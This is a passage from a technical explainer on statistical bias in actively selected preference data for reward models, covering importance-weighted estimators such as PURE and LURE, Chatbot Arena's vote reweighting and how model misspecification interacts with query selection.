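The theorem does not cover a learner that chooses queries for the information they provide, because that criterion does not inherently favour winners. Such a learner may stop asking about an option that always wins, since it can already predict the answer. The bias can then be in the opposite direction. In the example, the expected win rate would be 0.625 if the learner repeated the comparison only after a loss.

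A rule closer to preference learning is to ask a person about the same pair twice, and a third time only if the first two answers disagree. If the person prefers A with probability 0.7, the expected share of answers for A is 0.728. If the probability is 0.3, the expected share is 0.272, so the rule exaggerates the preference whichever option the person favors.

Statisticians still disagree about how much these long-run averages should matter. According to *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015), Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle in 1962 from two widely accepted principles, Mayo disputed the proof in 2014, and Gandenberger answered with a different proof. *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015) objects that accepting the principle rules out the direct ways of accounting for selection effects, such as stopping data collection when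 the results look good.

The cancellation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds however this dispute is resolved. The dispute is about whether a correct posterior is enough. A company that runs the same procedure with thousands of users has a practical reason to care about the procedure's average behaviour as well.

### Active learning bias

Machine learning researchers usually have a third quantity in mind, the average loss of a model over the situations in which people will use it. For a reward model, the loss on a comparison is typically −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, define active learning bias in these terms. If a learner selects M queries from a pool of N, the natural estimate of the loss is

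(1/M) × (sum of the losses on the selected queries)

If the queries are a random sample, the expected value of this estimate is the average loss on the pool. Active selection generally biases the estimate, usually upwards, because it favours unusual or surprising queries, which are harder to predict than typical ones.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a pool consists of easy comparisons, in which people choose the favoured option with probability 0.9, and the rest are hard comparisons, in which that probability is 0.6. A reward model that predicts these probabilities perfectly has an expected loss of 0.325 nats on each easy comparison and 0.673 on each hard one, so its average over the pool is 0.395. If uncertainty sampling makes three quarters of the selected comparisons hard, the average on the selected data is 0.586. Selection alone therefore makes this estimate of the pool average almost 50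 per cent too high.

Farquhar and colleagues measured the bias by estimating a fixed model's loss from actively selected data. The unweighted average overstated the loss for a linear regression and for a neural network that classified handwritten digits, but the bias was small for a data set of clothing images. Of 15 highly cited papers they checked on active learning for images with neural networks, two mentioned the bias and none addressed it.

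They reply to MacKay that the likelihood principle is controversial and that his argument assumes a correct model. They regard the bias as plainly a problem for a method that trains by minimising average loss, because the learner minimises the wrong average. How much this matters depends on whether a single reward model can get every probability right. The expected loss on any query is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so no other model can beat such a model under any mix of queries. Selecting the queries can then distort the estimate of its loss, but doesn't favour a wrong model. If no reward model gets every probability right, the mix of queries affects which errors remain in the fitted model.

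Active learning bias is different from overfitting, though both make the loss on training data misleading. Overfitting occurs because training has adjusted the model to the particular answers in that data. It happens with random samples too, and usually makes the loss look too low. Active learning bias is present even for a model that has never trained on the selected data, and it usually makes the loss look too high, so the two effects can partly cancel.

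### Inference error is a separate problem

The example with easy and hard comparisons has active learning bias but no inference error. Inference error can also occur without active learning bias. In the earlier example with one reward weight, all the queries were equally informative, so the choice between them made no difference, but the overconfident learner still understated its standard deviation by more than half.

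Correction weights, which count some answers more than others to make up for how the queries were selected, cannot fix that posterior. If the learner had drawn its queries uniformly at random, the weights that Farquhar and colleagues recommend would all equal 1. The weighted data would match the original data, so the same faulty computation would produce the same standard deviation.

An exact posterior under a correct model needs no weights, and adding them would distort it. For example, if two equally likely reward models give the same answer to a query probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, observing that answer once should move the odds between them from 1:1 to 9:1. Giving the answer a weight of 3 has the same effect as observing it three times, so the odds become 729:1.

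Inference error can still change the size of the active learning bias, because it changes which queries the learner selects. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) argues that this makes active learning an unreliable test of inference. Farquhar shows that biases from the selection procedure significantly affect results, and that the size of these biases differs between models in ways unrelated to the quality of the posterior. When two inference methods reach different accuracy in an active learning experiment, the more accurate one may therefore have the worse posterior. Farquhar adds that removing the selection bias eliminates one confounder but may leave others.

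## How can the bias be corrected, and when does correction help?

Weighting can remove active learning bias from an estimate of average loss. If a rule selects some comparisons more often than random sampling would, each of those answers should count for less. Dividing each loss by the probability that the rule selected that comparison corrects for this, provided that the probability is known and never zero.

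### Queries that arrive one at a time

The arithmetic is simplest when comparisons arrive in a stream and the learner decides on the spot whether to ask about each one. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, describe a procedure with four steps for each arriving item t:

1. Compute a probability p_t from the item and the answers so far.
2. Toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability p_t.
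3. On heads, ask for the answer and store it with weight 1/p_t. On tails, move on.
4. Fit the model that minimises the weighted sum of losses.

The estimated loss of any fixed model is this weighted sum divided by the number of items that arrived, including those the learner skipped. An item with loss ℓ adds ℓ/p_t with probability p_t and nothing otherwise, so it adds ℓ on average. This holds however p_t was computed, even from a very poor posterior.

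In the earlier example, 80 per cent of comparisons were easy, with an expected loss of 0.325 nats, and the rest were hard, with an expected loss of 0.673. Suppose 1,000 comparisons arrive, and the learner queries 5 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones. It collects about 40 easy answers and 120 hard ones, and their unweighted average loss is 0.586. With weights of 20 for easy answers and 1.67 for hard ones, the estimate averages 0.395, the correct expected loss across all comparisons.

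Weighting the answers corrects the bias but increases the variance. When a person gives the unlikely answer to an easy comparison, the loss is 2.3 nats, and the weight of 20 makes that one answer 12 per cent of the whole estimate. With 160 answers, weighting still reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.19 nats to 0.09. With only 16 answers, it increases the error from 0.22 to 0.29. More answers reduce the variance but not the bias, so correction helps once there are enough of them.

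Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p_t never falls below some fixed minimum, the weighted estimates converge to the true losses for any finite set of candidate models, even if none of them is correct. The guarantee is loose when that minimum is small. For 1,000 candidates, it ensures with 95 per cent confidence that the estimates are within 0.1 of the true losses (on a scale from 0 to 1) after about 2,100 items have arrived if the learner asks about all of them, but only after about 850,000 if the minimum is 0.05.

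They therefore also propose a way of choosing p_t that keeps the variance down. The learner maintains a set of candidates that have done well so far, and sets p_t to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the new item. Dividing by p_t then never raises the difference in loss between two of these candidates above 1. If all the candidates agree, p_t is zero and the learner skips the item. This doesn't harm the comparison between them, because the item would have changed all their losses equally. But it can harm a model outside the set, which may have needed that answer.

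### A pool that shrinks as the system draws from it

Most preference learners choose queries from a fixed pool and ask each one only once. Plain weights fail here because each draw can only represent the queries still in the pool.

Suppose a reward model has losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 on a pool of four comparisons, so the average is 2. The system selects two comparisons without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the remaining losses. Suppose it draws the loss of 4 first, with probability 4/8, and then the loss of 2, with probability 2/4. Their unweighted average is 3, which is too high. The plain weight is 1/(Nq), where N is the pool size and q is the probability of the draw, so both weights are 0.5. The first weighted loss is 2, which equals the pool average. The second is 1, because it estimates only the remaining three comparisons' contribution to the average, (2 + 1 + 1)/4.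 Averaging the two weighted losses gives 1.5, which is too low.

Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding back the losses that the system already knows. Let L_m be the loss on the m-th selected query and q_m the probability with which the rule picked it, given the earlier picks. Each draw then gives its own estimate of the pool average:

a_m = L_m/(N q_m) + (L_1 + … + L_(m−1))/N

In the example, a_2 is 1 + 4/4 = 2. Farquhar and colleagues call the average of the a_m the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. ("Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss.)

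PURE gives early draws more weight than late ones, even when their order carries no information. If the system draws two of the four comparisons completely at random, their PURE weights are 1.25 and 0.75. Drawing a value of 4 and then a value of 2 gives an estimate of 3.25, while drawing them in the opposite order gives 2.75.

Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes this dependence on position. If M is the number of queries selected in total, the estimate is

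(1/M) × (v_1 L_1 + … + v_M L_M)

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

Just before the m-th draw, N − m + 1 queries remain, so random choice would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The term 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) is this probability divided by q_m, the actual probability of picking the chosen query. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as the selection covers more of the pool, because an estimate that uses almost every query needs little correction.

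For the draw of 4 and then 2, the weights are

v_1 = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.5) − 1) = 2/3

v_2 = 1 + (2/2) × (1/(3 × 0.5) − 1) = 2/3

and the estimate is (2/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2)/2 = 2, the correct average. This is no coincidence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the selection probabilities are proportional to the losses, both estimators equal the pool average exactly, whichever queries come up. No real system can select this way, because it would have to know every loss in advance, but the result shows that good selection can make the corrected estimate more precise as well as unbiased.

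LURE is a weighted average of the a_m that gives more weight to the later ones, which contain more losses that are known exactly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, LURE's variance is never higher than PURE's.

### What a wrong posterior does to the weights

Suppose now that a wrong posterior marks the comparison with a loss of 4 as uninteresting, so that the rule picks it first with a probability of only 0.05. If it comes up anyway, its weight is

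v_1 = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.05) − 1) = 3.67

If the second draw is random and yields the loss of 2, with a weight of 1, the estimate is (3.67 × 4 + 2)/2 = 8.3, more than four times the true average. PURE would give 11.25.

The table gives the average and typical error of each estimate over many repetitions, assuming that the other three comparisons split the remaining 95 per cent probability equally in the first draw and that the second draw is random.

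| Selection | Plain average: mean | Plain average: typical error | LURE: mean | LURE: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the losses | 2.50 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 0 |
| At random | 2.00 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Misled by the wrong posterior | 1.82 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 1.52 |

LURE is unbiased in every row, but in the last row its estimates average about 1.7 in 95 per cent of runs and 8 in the other 5 per cent. The correction has turned the posterior's error into variance, so anyone who runs the procedure only once would do better to leave out the weights.

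A common remedy is to limit the weights. In *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019) drop every answer whose weight exceeds a threshold, which adds some bias but lowers variance. In the last row of the table, a threshold of 3 would lower LURE's mean to 1.63 but halve its typical error, to 0.78. Yan and colleagues derive a threshold that rises with the amount of data, because more data reduces variance but not bias. However, the dropped answers are about comparisons that the selection rule neglected, so a low threshold partly restores that neglect.

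### Rules that always take the top query

A rule that always asks the top-scoring query selects it with probability 1 and every other query with probability 0. No weight can make up for an answer the system could never collect. In the four-item example, a rule that always took the losses of 4 and then 2 would have LURE weights of 1/2 and 1/3 and an estimate of 1.33. If a rule permanently ignores certain queries, both estimators in effect count the losses on them as zero, so the bias is the sum of those losses divided by N.

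Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every query a chance of being selected. The first is softmax sampling, which selects each query with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. In the earlier example, an overconfident posterior reduced a query's estimated information gain from 0.368 to 0.017 nats. At a temperature of 0.1, this error makes the query about 33 times less likely to be selected relative to the others, and at 0.05 about 1,100 times. A low temperature therefore concentrates selection on high-scoring queries but makes the weights more sensitive to inference error.

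The second is to reserve a share of the queries for random choice, as in forced exploration, and take the top query otherwise. This bounds the weights, but it can leave most of the total weight on a few random answers. Suppose a system selects 50 queries from a pool of 1,000 and chooses one in ten of them at random. A query chosen at random then has a weight of almost 10, and one chosen by the selection rule has a weight of about 0.05 or less. The five or so random answers carry about 98 per cent of the total weight, so the corrected estimate is scarcely more precise than one from five random queries. Softmax sampling at a moderate temperature makes better use of the answers because its probabilities vary more smoothly.

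Either way, the system has to record each selection probability at the time of the draw, because the next answer changes the posterior used to compute it. Farquhar and colleagues observe that estimates of information gain are often so noisy that the choice is already partly random. That noise gives lower-ranked queries some chance of being selected, but taking the top noisy score doesn't give the probabilities. Adding deliberate randomness with a known distribution does, and it takes almost no extra computation.

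### Correction against overfitting

An unbiased estimate of the loss should be a better training target. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by fitting models with and without the weights to actively selected data.

The weights helped when the model was a straight line but the data did not lie on one. Active selection favoured unusual points, and the unweighted line bent towards them. The weighted line nearly matched the line that labels for the whole pool would have given, and its loss on new data was close to the best possible even with few labels.

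The second model was a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 weights, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST. Farquhar and colleagues made the classes unequal in size and some labels wrong, so that active learning bias would matter more. They selected images using a softmax version of expected information gain. LURE estimated a fixed network's loss without bias and with lower variance than the plain average. Yet networks trained with LURE did slightly worse on test images than networks trained without its weights, and the drop in accuracy was a little larger than the rise in loss. Results were similar on a balanced version of the digits and on images of clothing. LURE's weights made almost no difference when Monte Carlo dropout replaced the original inference method.

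Farquhar and colleagues' explanation is that overfitting and active learning bias tend to offset each other, and their measurements fit this. Overfitting was small compared with active learning bias for the straight line, about equal and opposite to it for the digits, and larger for the clothing images. On this view, active selection accidentally acts as regularisation (a restraint on fitting the training data too closely), and the weights remove that restraint.

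The measurements are not quite conclusive. Training depends on how the estimated loss changes from one setting of the network's parameters to another, so adding the same amount to the loss at every setting would not change the trained network. Two errors can therefore cancel in the estimated loss while their effects on the trained network do not cancel. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. A network flexible enough to fit every answer in its data perfectly has the same best fit under any positive importance weights, so the weights can change only the path that training takes. Farquhar and colleagues note that Byrd and Lipton had already questioned the value of importance weights in deep learning.

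### Which reward models stand to gain?

Farquhar and colleagues draw five rules of thumb from these results. LURE should help more when the selection probabilities are close to proportional to the losses, when overfitting is mild, and when the data are very unbalanced. It matters less when the training data differ from the test data for other reasons, because that difference will outweigh the active learning bias. It is usually worth using to evaluate a finished model, because overfitting is no longer a concern at that stage.

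They did not test reward models, but the rules suggest where correction might help. A reward function that is linear in a few features resembles the straight line, since it cannot match every answer and has little capacity to overfit. A large network fine-tuned on a few thousand comparisons resembles the digit classifier. A linear head on a frozen language model falls in between, depending on the number of features and answers.

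The first rule causes a problem only when answers are noisy. If the learner knows that both answers to a pair are equally likely, the pair has a high expected loss, 0.693 nats, but no expected information gain. Sampling in proportion to the losses would pick such pairs often, while sampling by information gain picks them rarely and has to give them large weights when it does. The queries that are most informative for training a reward model may therefore be a poor choice for measuring its loss, and an engineer who needs to do both may do better with a separate set of queries for evaluation.

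If the pool differs in a known way from the target distribution (the mix of situations in which people will use the reward model), the weights can correct for that difference as well as for the selection bias. The new weight is the old weight times the query's probability under the target, divided by its probability under the pool. As before, the selection rule must give every query that the target includes some chance of being selected.

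### Chatbot Arena's weights

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, has applied this kind of correction to preferences on a large scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads the replies of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model rather than to each reply, but the statistics are the same.

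The query here is a pair of models. Chiang and colleagues sample each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate. The interval's width after n votes is proportional to 1/√n, so a pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be sampled as an otherwise similar pair with 100.

They then fit the scores by minimising the sum of the losses, each divided by the probability of sampling that pair. This aims to recover the scores that a uniform mix of all pairs would give. Plain inverse weights are enough because the same pair of models can be sampled again with a new prompt, so the pool of pairs never shrinks.

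The confidence intervals assume that every pair's sampling probability stays above some positive minimum, but the published sampling rule, taken literally, does not guarantee this. If the model listed second in a pair has lost every vote so far, the rule estimates the pair's variance as zero and would never sample that pair again. Setting a lower limit on the sampling probabilities prevents this.

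The company that now runs the site, first called LMArena and later Arena, has since changed the method. In July 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an improved scheme that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It said to expect higher variance, wider confidence intervals and more ties in the ranking. The scheme is part of the open-source package described in LMArena's *arena rank*, so outsiders can check the code. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, public models now typically have an equal probability of being sampled, though some new and leading models have a higher one. The page says the reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the company sets these probabilities.

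That claim needs qualification. If the weights come from the observed number of votes for each pair instead of from recorded probabilities, every pair's average counts equally, however many votes it rests on. These averages are biased when earlier results influence how often a pair comes up, as in the example of the option that gets a second comparison only after a win. The effect should be small for Arena, which mostly samples uniformly and requires at least 1,000 votes for a model before publishing its score. But the claim would not hold for a preference learner with a few dozen adaptively chosen answers.

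It also leaves open whether a uniform mix of pairs is the right target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, lists unbiased sampling of pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. If the formula were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some scores less certain but would not shift them in the long run, and the weights would only add variance. But the formula is not exactly right, so the mix matters. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores predict. No single set of scores fits both these pairs and the rest, so the scores depend on how much weight each kind of pair gets. A uniform mix is a conventional choice of weights, and it gives near-copies more influence when a company lists many versions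 of its model.

Reweighting pairs of models does not correct other changes in the data. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder. The votes also favoured the reply on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each of these two voting biases to the Bradley–Terry formula. This was the appropriate remedy because the model of how people vote was wrong, and reweighting the pairs would not have fixed it.

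### Reusing selected answers

Preference data are often used to train models other than the one that selected them. An engineer may choose queries with a small, fast ensemble and then train a much larger reward model on the answers, or reuse the answers a year later to train a new architecture. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) call the first model the selector and the second the consumer. They count a data set as reusable if the consumer learns more from it, on average, than from a random sample of the same size.

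Van Tulder and Loog accept that importance weights make the loss unbiased for any model, but argue that no method can make selected data reusable for every consumer. The weights restore the average importance of a neglected region, but not its detail. For example, suppose a random sample would include 100 comparisons about medical advice and the selector picks only 5. With a weight of 20 each, those 5 count as much as 100, but they still cover only 5 situations. A consumer that has to learn fine distinctions within medical advice would do better with the random sample.

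Large weights can also directly distort what the consumer learns. Van Tulder and Loog constructed a data set with two dense clusters and a sparse ring of outliers around them, in which each outlier had the opposite label to the nearest cluster. A linear classifier selected the data and a quadratic one learned from them. With the right density of outliers, the quadratic classifier consistently did worse than with randomly selected data, and in many runs a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted its fit. They found the failure hard to provoke, as it disappeared in small samples and did not affect two linear consumers.

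On public data sets, they found that reuse worked for some combinations of data set, selector and consumer and failed for others. Earlier studies that they review looked for a rule to predict when reuse works, such as that similar classifiers can share data, but could not confirm one. Melikidze and colleagues' InfoMax results are an example with preferences, because the selected data did worse than random pairs only in direct fine-tuning.

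Yan and colleagues consider the opposite situation, in which a learner starts with a log of old answers and can ask some new questions. Suppose that 10,000 comparisons of one kind passed through the old system, which queried 1 per cent of them, and another 1,000 pass through the new system, which queries half. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its own system's query probability gives the old answers a weight of 100 and the new ones a weight of 2. Yan and colleagues instead treat all the answers as coming from one mixed policy that queried 600 of the 11,000 comparisons, so every answer has a weight of 18.3. The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is lower because no answer has an extreme weight.

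They also direct new questions towards the regions that the old log covers least. This may be the most useful correction for a preference learner, because new answers add information that giving old answers more weight cannot. It requires the old selection probabilities, though, so if a company publishes preference data without them, later users will find the correction much harder.

### Recent weights that correct other faults

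Several papers from 2026 weight comparisons when training on preferences, but for reasons that have little to do with how a system chose its queries.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deals with wrong labels in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives a weight of 1 to every comparison whose label agrees with the current model and adjusts the weight only when the label disagrees. With 10 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the trained model matched the strongest recent alternative. Combining this method with active selection could be risky, because a useful query is often one whose answer contradicts the model, and an overconfident model might discount the answers that would correct it. Inverse-probability weights don't depend on whether the model agrees with an answer.

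*Patterning in Practice* (2026) addresses reward models that rely on surface cues. These cues predict the preferred reply in the original training data, so restoring a random sample's mix would not remove them. The paper instead estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on several kinds of test question, then works backwards to the weights that would produce the desired change. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns weights for comparisons from sources of varying quality, many of them labelled by language models.

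Labels from language models also complicate selection. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies a learner that queries a language model whose judgements differ systematically from people's. The choice of queries determines how strongly each of the judge's errors affects each feature of the reward. Inverse-probability weights would restore the errors' average effect over the pool, but the reward model would still learn the judge's preferences instead of people's.

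## What does active selection do when the model of the person is wrong?

When the model of the person is misspecified, the reward model that the posterior converges to depends on which queries the learner asked. This is true even when inference is exact, and even though the selection probabilities still cancel in Bayes' rule.

### Where an exact posterior settles

Over many answers, the logarithm of the odds between two reward models grows in proportion to the number of answers, in favour of the model whose predictions are closer on average to the person's true answer probabilities. R. H. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the closest model in the class:

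θ*(q) = the θ that minimises Σ q(x) × KL(f(x), m(x, θ))

Here q(x) is query x's share of all the queries asked, f(x) is the true probability that the person answers "A", and m(x, θ) is the probability under reward model θ. For yes/no answers, the KL divergence is f ln(f/m) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − m)), which is zero only if f and m are equal. A model that matches f everywhere therefore minimises the sum whatever q is. If no model does, the minimiser is a compromise between queries, weighted by q. Berk's result is for queries drawn independently from a fixed mix, but the same formula applies to chosen queries if their shares converge.

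*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) gives the compromise for a linear model fitted by least squares as (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀμ. Each row of F lists the features of one query, and μ lists the true average answers. If the truth is linear, so that μ = Fθ, the compromise equals θ whichever queries are used. Otherwise it still depends on F, and so on the choice of queries.

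For example, suppose the options in each preference query differ by either one or four units of some feature, and the person cares less and less about each extra unit. The true log-odds of choosing the larger amount are 1 for a one-unit difference and 2 for a four-unit difference. The learner's Bradley–Terry model assumes the log-odds are w times the difference, so no value of w fits both.

| Queries asked | Long-run w | Predicted choice, one unit (true value 0.73) | Predicted choice, four units (true value 0.88) |
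|---|---|---|---|
| Only one-unit | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 90% one-unit, 10% four-unit | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Only four-unit | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Both terms of expected information gain are averages over models in the class, so the gain measures how much those models disagree and does not reflect anything they all leave out. Once the posterior over w is narrow, the gain is roughly half its variance times d²p(1 − p), where d is the difference and p the predicted probability. At w = 0.5, a four-unit query scores about seven times as high as a one-unit query. The learner therefore keeps asking four-unit queries and settles at w = 0.50. The model fits those answers perfectly, so they don't reveal that it is wrong.

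If 90 per cent of the pool consists of one-unit queries, random selection would settle at 0.82. Its expected loss on the pool would be 0.009 nats above the minimum set by the person's own randomness, compared with 0.024 for active selection.

Forced exploration does little to correct this by itself. If the learner draws a tenth of its queries at random from the pool, w settles at 0.506, and if it draws half at random, w settles at 0.55. The random answers contain evidence of the misfit, but the four-unit answers outweigh them in the fit. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its selection probability moves the limit of w to 0.82, the value it reaches when the learner chooses every query at random.

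### Simulated curves

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested selection by expected information gain in simulations where the researchers knew the truth. In the first set, the true answers followed a quadratic curve over inputs from 0 to 100, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and made 100 queries. Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and measured the loss on inputs drawn at random from the whole range.

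With the quadratic and cubic models, active selection lowered the loss faster than random selection, and both methods reached the same loss as the best model in the class. With the straight line, the only misspecified model of the three, active selection ended with a higher loss than random selection.

This happens because the variance of a straight line's prediction is always greatest at one end of the range, so the learner asks only about 0 and 100. In the long run, the fitted line passes through the true curve at both ends, whatever the curve does in between. For any quadratic curve, the average squared gap between the curve and this line is six times the average squared gap for the best line.

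Sloman and colleagues express the harm as the percentage by which the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best model in the class. They measure misspecification by the average KL divergence between that best model and the truth. The harm increased with misspecification, both for the line and for a quadratic fitted to a cubic curve.

In this kind of regression, the posterior covariance, and therefore the choice of queries, does not depend on the answers. The learner asks the same queries however wrong its model is, which rules out the explanation Sloman and colleagues had expected, that a more mistaken model chooses worse queries. Instead, greater misspecification makes an unrepresentative set of queries more harmful. Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restricted the inputs in other ways, without active selection.

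### Simulated preferences

The second set of simulations concerned choices between a gamble and nothing. Each gamble offered a gain G with probability p and a loss L (a negative amount) otherwise. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in a simple version with one unknown parameter α between 0 and 1:

V = p G^α − (1 − p)(−L)^α

P(accept the gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−εV))

The sensitivity ε, which Sloman and colleagues fixed at 1, sets how closely choices follow values. The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better:

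V = w(p) G^α − w(1 − p) Λ (−L)^α, with w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

γ controls how people distort probabilities, and Λ, which ranged from 1 to 2, sets how much more losses count than equal gains. Sloman and colleagues chose parameters whose effects no value of α in the learner's model could reproduce.

In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner made 100 queries from a pool of 200 randomly generated gambles, and Sloman and colleagues measured the loss on all 200, weighted equally. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, active and random selection both nearly reached the loss of the true model, and active selection did so sooner. When they followed prospect theory, active selection ended with a systematically higher loss than random selection. Greater misspecification again predicted more harm, though less strongly than for the curves.

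Answers to a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10 can be clear evidence of loss aversion, but the learner has no reason to select this query. Under its model, the gain and the loss cancel for every α, so every candidate predicts a 0.5 probability of acceptance and the expected information gain is exactly zero. Yet a person with α = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5 who does not distort probabilities accepts this gamble only 31 per cent of the time. Even if the learner did select the query, the answers would not change its estimate of α.

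### Does it help to assume noisier answers?

Sloman and colleagues found that active selection harms a learner less if its model assumes more noise than there is. In the curve simulations, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the harm. In the gamble simulations, where a lower ε means more noise, lowering the assumed ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the harm. In a third set of simulations, with yes/no answers generated by a quadratic curve, assuming more noise reduced the harm but never eliminated it.

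Assuming more noise could help by changing which queries the learner asks or by widening its predictions. To separate these effects, Sloman and colleagues repeated the curve simulations with an assumed noise of 1,000 but kept the queries the learner had chosen under an assumed noise of 100. The harm fell by almost as much as when the queries changed too, so nearly all of the benefit came from wider predictions. They ran this test only on the curves.

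That result makes the protection weaker than it sounds. For a fixed set of queries, the posterior settles on the same line whatever noise is assumed. The assumed noise does change the penalty for missing the curve, because the loss contains the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance. Assuming a noise standard deviation ten times as large cuts that penalty to a hundredth. The next table gives the long-run expected loss in nats for two curves, with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 on x².

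| Coefficient of x² | Assumed noise | Loss of the best line | Loss of the actively learned line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.30 | 7.69 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 7.83 | 7.85 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 7.14 | 12.69 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 7.84 | 7.90 |

Assuming more noise leaves the fitted line as wrong as before for both curves. For the gentler curve, it cuts the harm from 22 per cent to 0.2 per cent, mainly by making the best line's predictions much worse. The active learner's own loss rises slightly, from 7.69 to 7.85. For the steeper curve, the wide predictions are an improvement because they replace confidently wrong ones.

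With the extra noise, the highest value of Sloman and colleagues' misspecification measure across the simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85, and they suggest that the noise therefore also reduces misspecification. But the highest value is a poor guide, because the measure rose in every simulation where it had started below 1.81. This happened because the measure also counts the mismatch in noise, which contributes 1.81 even when the curve fits perfectly.

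The remedy is weaker still for a reward model whose scores can take any value. If the learner assumes a sensitivity of 0.1 instead of 1, the fitted scores grow ten times larger in the long run, and every predicted probability stays the same. Only the prior limits the scores, and its influence fades as answers accumulate. In the gamble simulations, the upper limit of 1 on α prevented this. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, and larger scores cannot cancel the effect of that assumption.

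Assuming more noise also increases the number of answers the learner needs. If it assumes ten times the noise, it gives each graded answer a hundredth of the weight, so it needs a hundred times as many for the same precision. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and also recommend more flexible models and some exploratory queries.

### Three parts of the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, look for a selection rule that works better under misspecification. They start by splitting the average squared error on the target distribution into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function in the model class for the target, and f̂ the one that the learner has fitted. Then

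error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term is the misspecification error, which no choice of queries can change. The second is the estimation error, the distance between the fitted model and the best one. The third is an interaction term, which is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they tend to offset each other.

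One of Tang and colleagues' test problems illustrates the first two terms. The true curve is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the learner fits a straight line, and the target distribution is uniform between −4 and 4. The best line is 2x − 1.67. A learner that queries only the two ends fits 2x − 7, with a misspecification error of 5.7 and an estimation error of 28.4. More answers from the two ends would not reduce the estimation error, because it comes from the mix of queries.

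The interaction is zero in this problem, as it is whenever the model is a straight line. The gap between the curve and the best line is uncorrelated with every line over the target distribution, since otherwise a better line would exist. In nonlinear models the interaction can be negative, but the total can never fall below the misspecification error, because f̄ is by definition the best model available.

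Tang and colleagues then derive a bound that links the error to the training queries. Leaving out its exact constants, it is

error on the target ≤ C × (B² + K/n − c × A)

C is the largest ratio of a query's share of the target distribution to its share of the training queries. This ratio is the importance weight on each training query, so no weight exceeds C. B is the largest gap between f̄ and f*, A is the interaction averaged over the training queries, and c is a positive constant. K/n shrinks as the number of answers n grows.

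In the earlier example of active learning bias, easy comparisons made up 80 per cent of the pool but only a quarter of the selected queries, so C is 3.2. The misspecification part of the bound, C × B², is then 3.2 times as large as under random selection, however many answers the learner collects. If the learner never asks about part of the target, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that the learner picks the model with the lowest training error from a finite set of candidates. A Bayesian learner does not quite do this.

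A positive interaction raises the error when averaged over the target queries but lowers the bound when averaged over the training queries. The two formulas are consistent, because they average over different queries and a smaller bound need not mean a smaller error. But the opposite effects make the bound an uncertain guide to which queries to ask.

### The R-IDeA rule

Tang and colleagues' selection rule, R-IDeA, multiplies three factors. The first is the expected information gain. The second rewards queries that make the training set resemble the target distribution:

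1 − λ × (distance from the target after adding the query) / (distance before)

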